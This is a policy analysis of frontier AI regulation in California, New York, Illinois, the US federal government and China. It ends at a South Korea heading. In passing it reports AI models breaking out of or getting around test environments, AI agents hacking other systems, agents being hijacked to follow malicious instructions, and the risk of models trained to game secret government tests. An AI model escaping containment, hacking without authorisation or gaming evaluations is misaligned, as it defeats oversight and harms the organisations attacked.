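Illinois, by contrast, added to the California model. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

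| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
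| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement for large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

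The three laws are closer to a "de facto national compliance standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them, than to the emerging patchwork of state AI laws that Levi and colleagues see. Their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are nearly identical, and a developer can write one framework to satisfy all three. A company that operates nationwide will have to prepare for the 72-hour deadline anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid the laws unless federal law displaces them.

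The shorter deadline is also harder to put off. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its internal investigation to finish. New York's law has similar wording. But both states use California's list of incidents, so developers still don't have to report a theft of model weights if nobody is injured as a result.

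New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. This requirement is somewhat like a license, but neither law provides for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The requirement will mainly help the states identify the developers they regulate and pay the staff who regulate them.

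New York's RAISE Act lets the state's new regulatory office write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident, without going back to the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. It can make rules to accept an equivalent federal system of incident reporting, and another department can recommend new definitions to the legislature.

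Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California does. Its specific rules cover the same safety staff as California's, but the legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

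The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

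Illinois's mandatory audit goes well beyond the laws of California and New York, under which a company mostly checks itself. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test its framework required, or left the results out of its transparency report. But the audit measures compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency, which lets the company set its own safety standards. A developer with a lax framework could follow it, pass the audit and release a dangerous model, because the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe. The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

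### A worked example: revenue of $400 million, then $600 million

Suppose a company with no affiliates has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and offers it in all three states. Its revenue is $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. Under each law, a developer's size depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so the company is an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027 and becomes a large one on January 1, 2028.

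| Duty | 2027, after revenue of $400 million | 2028, after revenue of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against covered whistleblowers | California and Illinois | California and Illinois |
| Published framework that the company must follow | No | Yes |
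| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state on internal use | No | Yes |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | No | California and Illinois |
| Disclosure statement | No | New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | No | Illinois |
| Civil penalties under the acts for transparency and reporting failures | No | Yes |

The audit duty starts 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, so in this example it starts on March 31, 2028. If a parent company with $200 million in revenue of its own had owned the developer in 2026, their combined revenue would have passed $500 million, and the developer would have qualified as large a year earlier.

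If the company failed to report an incident in 2027, it would break all three laws but owe no civil penalty under any of them. In 2028, the same failure could cost it up to $1 million in each state as a first violation, or $3 million in total, which is less than two days of its revenue.

Investors can pay for an enormous training run at a company with hardly any sales, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue might build a model as dangerous as its larger rivals' without having to publish a safety framework. California's lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor guide to how advanced a company's models are.

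### How California has enforced its law

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

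*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a more specific complaint that the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it committed to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

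OpenAI had published assessments of these models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that policy doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer document shows how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI seems either to have broken its own framework by never assigning them, or to have assigned them privately and left required results out of its transparency reports. Its best defense is probably that the other assessments were equivalent, but that is hard to argue for loss of control if the other policy has no such category. If a court agreed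 with the Midas Project on all three releases and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has put more effort into the hacking incidents. On September 30 he said that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called the matter "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). At about the same time he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

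On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and of testing, without adequate safeguards, models that it knew to be dangerous. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still come up in such a case, since the unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes. Under the older laws, the state is asking for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty.

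No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The law had been in force for only eleven months, so this may reflect slow investigation more than reluctance to enforce it. But the Midas Project's September allegation shouldn't take long to investigate, because it concerns published documents that anyone can compare.

### Can the state check what companies tell it?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma behind the case for a law like SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may happen before they act. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government verifies what they disclose.

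California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Under SB 53, the state receives incident reports, summaries and whistleblower reports, and can penalize false statements. The statute doesn't let officials test a model or demand access to it, as the EU's AI Office can. Attorney General Bonta had to rely on his office's general subpoena power to seek information from OpenAI. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but it suggests that even a state with subpoena power can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer.

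The Carnegie report supports SB 53 as a first step and argues that more should follow. It recommends that California strengthen the system of organizations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could speed up progress sharply. Much of the law's effect will depend on decisions that officials make while carrying it out, such as how much detail they expect in a framework and which incident reports they examine first.

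The report also observes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. This weakens the argument for waiting, because a law meant mainly to gather evidence made more sense when there was little evidence that models would break into other organizations' systems.

Few people have the skills to do this checking, and the companies want to hire them too. Michael Chen, who helped write the report, has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

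Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will give the public its first official figures. The law requires the office to combine the information and remove names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

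## What can the US federal government require before a model is released?

Congress has not passed a law that lets a federal agency license a foundation model, test it without the developer's consent, or stop its release. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an AI medical device off the market, but no agency has that power over general models. State laws don't provide it either, so as of December 2026 no American official has clear legal authority to make a developer delay a release. The federal government relies on presidential orders, agreements with developers and informal pressure. Several bills in Congress would give it real powers, and at least one would require approval before release.

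### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and what testers found when they tried to make the model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

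An executive order directs the executive branch. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute has already given the president that power. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industrial production for national defense and collect information about industry. The order used the Act to collect information but gave the Commerce Department no power to reject a model, so a company could have reported terrible test results and still released the model.

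President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same 10^26 threshold.

### What the 2026 order asks of developers

The Miami Herald reported that the Trump administration considered mandatory reviews of frontier models but dropped the idea. An unsigned draft of Trump's executive order would have asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21, 2026, but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributes this to reported concerns from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. The version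 Trump signed on June 2 has a 30-day window, which A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, sets up this process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
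2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The developer's participation is voluntary. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, and early access could help the agencies find weak points in hospital or bank software before attackers have the same model. But they can't delay a release because of what they find. The order provides no penalty for a company that declines to take part or gives the government two days instead of thirty. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

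The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model.

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it is not classified, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The White House had still not published the framework in September.

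The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the review procedure. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell how long a review usually takes, what the government promises to do with a model it receives, or whether smaller developers get the same terms as the three companies that saw the draft.

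By December the government's influence seemed to go well beyond the text of the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration's current approach already amounts to requiring approval before release. It also reports that the White House's SI Force (Super Intelligence Force), which Trump announced in October, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

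No federal statute requires those audits. Developers may well comply anyway, because the government is a large customer and can create problems for them in other ways. Such informal pressure can work quickly, which is an advantage when a model is dangerous. But it gives developers no written standard to meet and no formal order to challenge in court. The public also has little assurance that the pressure will continue, or that officials will apply it equally to companies the president likes and dislikes.

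### What CAISI can test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the federal government's civilian testing body for AI. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

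Outside testers of this kind find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI reported that in 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, but it has to wait until the developer publishes the weights. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, but it came too late to affect the release.

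A developer can stop cooperating with CAISI, and a president can reorganize the center or give its work to someone else. The 2026 order doesn't mention CAISI and has the NSA decide which models are covered. A House draft from June 2026 would have made the center more secure by establishing it in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

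### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts," a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so using powers Congress has given it, but a president can't do so just by signing an order.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. He also directed Commerce to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding to put pressure on states with such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption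 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

The order suggests that the task force could challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. Neither argument looks strong against California's SB 53. There is no federal rule on frontier safety for it to conflict with. The commerce argument looks weak because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration's preemption effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026. SB 53 was still in force in December. Overturning the states' frontier laws will probably require an act of Congress.

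Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer releases the same model in every state and shouldn't have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Without a national rule, the strictest large state could set policy for the whole country. The federal government also has classified threat intelligence that no state has. The sponsors of one House bill want a uniform standard to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

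For frontier safety, a patchwork of differing state laws is still mostly a prediction, because the three state laws are so similar. The patchwork argument would be stronger if, say, ten states each required a different test.

One argument for keeping state laws is that states acted when Congress didn't. Illinois improved on California's law within a year by adding outside audits, and a federal ban on state laws would end such experiments. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, with government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

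Preemption could still strengthen regulation if the federal rule were much tougher than the state laws it replaced. The drawback would come later, if the rule went out of date and Congress was slow to update it.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most developed proposal on frontier models began as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June.

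The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It targeted the frontier safety laws and a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, among others, according to ArcaMax's reprint of a news report. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

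In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much tougher bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The state laws let a company choose its own standards, but this bill would make any framework below the federal minimum illegal.

The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company with $400 million in annual revenue and an enormous training budget escapes most duties under the state laws but would count as large under the bill. A lab with almost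 no sales would still avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent.

Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each.

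This is a safety standard, which the Illinois audit lacks, but it is very hard to apply. For example, two competent verifiers could disagree about whether to pass a model that will probably speed up drug research but has a one in ten thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic. The bill lets each verifier propose its own methods, which the under secretary must find adequate before granting a license.

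Developers also pick their own verifiers, so a lenient verifier might attract more clients. To counter this, verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

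The bill would greatly improve incident reporting. It covers any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, whereas California's law covers them only if they cause death or injury. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill also sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft.

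The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model just below 10^26.

### Who could stop a release?

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's law does. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

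A company that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Ignoring a 90-day order for its full length could therefore bring a fine of up to $900 million for a single violation, and doing so willfully would also be a crime. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million.

A developer still wouldn't need permission to release a model. The secretary would have to learn of the danger in time, and a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer the model. That delay might be short enough for a closed model, but not for one with open weights.

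The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that now pressures developers informally would have to produce written findings and defend them. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the government could lose some of its current freedom to act on weaker evidence.

A draft bill from Anthropic drew a similar objection in October. According to a Politico report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that California's law defines. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. In *Anthropic’s weak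 AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The stronger bills of late 2026

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Supporters saw this preemption as an improvement on the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, praised the "narrower preemption" and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI still objected to the preemption, and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires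 Critical Changes*.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"). It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By December, the leading proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised in November, no longer preempts them, and the SAFE AI Act doesn't either. The SAFE AI Act is sponsored by Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan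 AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy's support is notable because the case for preemption has come largely from Republicans, and she wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went further with the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR and SAFE AI the strongest federal AI bills so far, and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

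| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an imminent catastrophe | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Federal government, for dangerous models | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside evaluators, under a new Commerce regulator | Federal government, in a serious and immediate danger | Kept |
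| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Federal government, by refusing approval | Kept |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Federal government, in an imminent catastrophe | Some blocked |

An emergency power and a license differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under an emergency power, the developer may release the model unless the government can show a danger, whereas a license makes the developer wait until the government is satisfied. Licensing is therefore much better at catching a danger that nobody has noticed yet. But it also delays every safe model, and a regulator with too few experts could hold up useful products for months.

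### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation more ambitious than the company's October draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training runs in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the other proposals barely address this kind of internal use. Amodei opposes a general pause.

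Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry, or its biggest companies, bending regulation to its own advantage. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, and rules that every competitor must follow can keep smaller rivals out. The worry is reasonable, especially when a company drafts the law that will govern it.

Sacks's objection fits some of these proposals better than others. The October draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic, so the company clearly had an interest in it. The waiting period would probably burden the leading developers most, since they have the strongest models to use for research. Congress could also protect small firms with spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. The objection would be strongest against a licensing system with high fixed costs and no exemption for smaller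 developers.

### What changes in January 2027

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

Control of Congress also changes in January, after the November elections. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Democrats wrote or co-wrote all three of the strongest proposals, so those bills should have a better chance of reaching a vote. Preemption without strong federal rules looks less likely to pass.

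The new majority can't easily make law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Investigating is much easier, since a committee can subpoena a developer's documents without the president's agreement. The testing framework that the White House kept private is an obvious document to request.

New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. If Congress preempts state laws after that, it will be canceling rules that developers already have to follow in three states.

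## How do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom regulate model developers?

Of these four countries, only China requires companies to go through a government process before offering a model to the public. That process focuses mainly on the content the model produces, and much less on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. South Korea has safety duties for very large models but hardly any penalties. Japan relies on guidance, and the United Kingdom has no law on frontier models.

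### China: a check before the public gets access

China's main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15, according to Conventus Law (2023).

Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. A general chatbot plainly could do both. Regulators treat the assessment and filing as a condition of opening to the public. The process is formally a filing but works much like an approval, and Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls it a release gate. There is no compute threshold, so a small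 model behind a popular chatbot needs the assessment as much as a huge one does.

The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and which a national standard has since built on. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company then tests the model roughly as follows:

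1. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
3. It puts at least 300 questions to the model that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.
4. It also asks at least 300 harmless questions, some of them on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

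The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. But a model can pass the second test with 100 bad answers in 1,000. That standard may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate text, but it would be useless for instructions on making a pathogen, because a single accurate answer could be enough for someone to make one.

The same document tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or be used for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks is specifically about these dangers, so companies don't have to reach a set score on them. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* likewise describes the 2023 measures as mostly concerned with the safety and security of information content.

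If a company breaks the measures, Article 21 mostly refers the authorities to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws have no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. In serious cases they can suspend the service. For a company with one popular app, suspension is probably a bigger threat than any fine in the American state laws.

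### What the Chinese rules leave out

China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. California's law at least requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use.

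Open-weight releases mostly fall outside the rules too, because publishing weights is not running a service. If a developer publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot on the model, the chatbot needs the assessment. Anyone else in China who builds a public service on the model needs one as well, and the *Basic Safety Requirements* tell them to use a model that has been through the filing. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to file if it wants Chinese customers, but not if it publishes only for users abroad.

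This gap matters because Chinese companies publish many of the world's best open-weight models. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government test environment. Testing a model's answers to politically sensitive questions is very unlikely to reveal that ability.

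The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has overseen a series of AI safety frameworks since 2024, the first of which already mentioned future AI that might copy itself and seek power. The third version, from September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). These frameworks are not binding law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has preferred updating them to issuing new binding rules since 2023. In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines on agents, telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. Outside safety assessments remain optional (AsiaOne). A Chinese foreign ministry official said in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

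### Labels on AI content

Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Users can see or hear some of these labels, such as a caption on a video, while others are hidden in the file's metadata, where a platform's software can find them. The labels help people recognize fakes but don't address other risks, such as a model that is good at hacking.

The CAC has nevertheless been most active on labelling. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's tougher enforcement partly to the labelling rules. According to Mills, the CAC sanctioned apps including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, which both belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The Chinese regulator therefore does act against large companies, but it has mostly done so over content.

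### The export-control proposal of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some would be banned from export, including technology for generating malicious code automatically. Others would need a license. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the proposal, lists the tests for large models. A model's core technology would need a license if the model meets any one of these conditions:

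- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

These controls cover the transfer of technology out of China and would not stop a company from releasing a model at home. They also do not apply to foreign customers who use a model through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

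Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, would be exempt. Open-sourcing technology that is not yet public would qualify for automatic licensing, which the commerce ministry described as near-immediate in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The magazine article gives the examples of Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu keeps ERNIE closed, so it would need a license to install the model on a foreign bank's servers, but the same bank could download the open version of Kimi K3.

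For most models, a developer could avoid the licensing burden by publishing the weights. This is backwards from a safety point of view, because an open-weight release is the one kind that a developer can't undo. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since China wants its open models to be used abroad but wants to keep its unpublished technology in the country. The ministry did say that one aim was to prevent misuse, and the ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits that aim.

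Public consultation on the draft list closed on November 15. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, so the final rules may be stricter than the draft.

### South Korea: a frontier law with small fines

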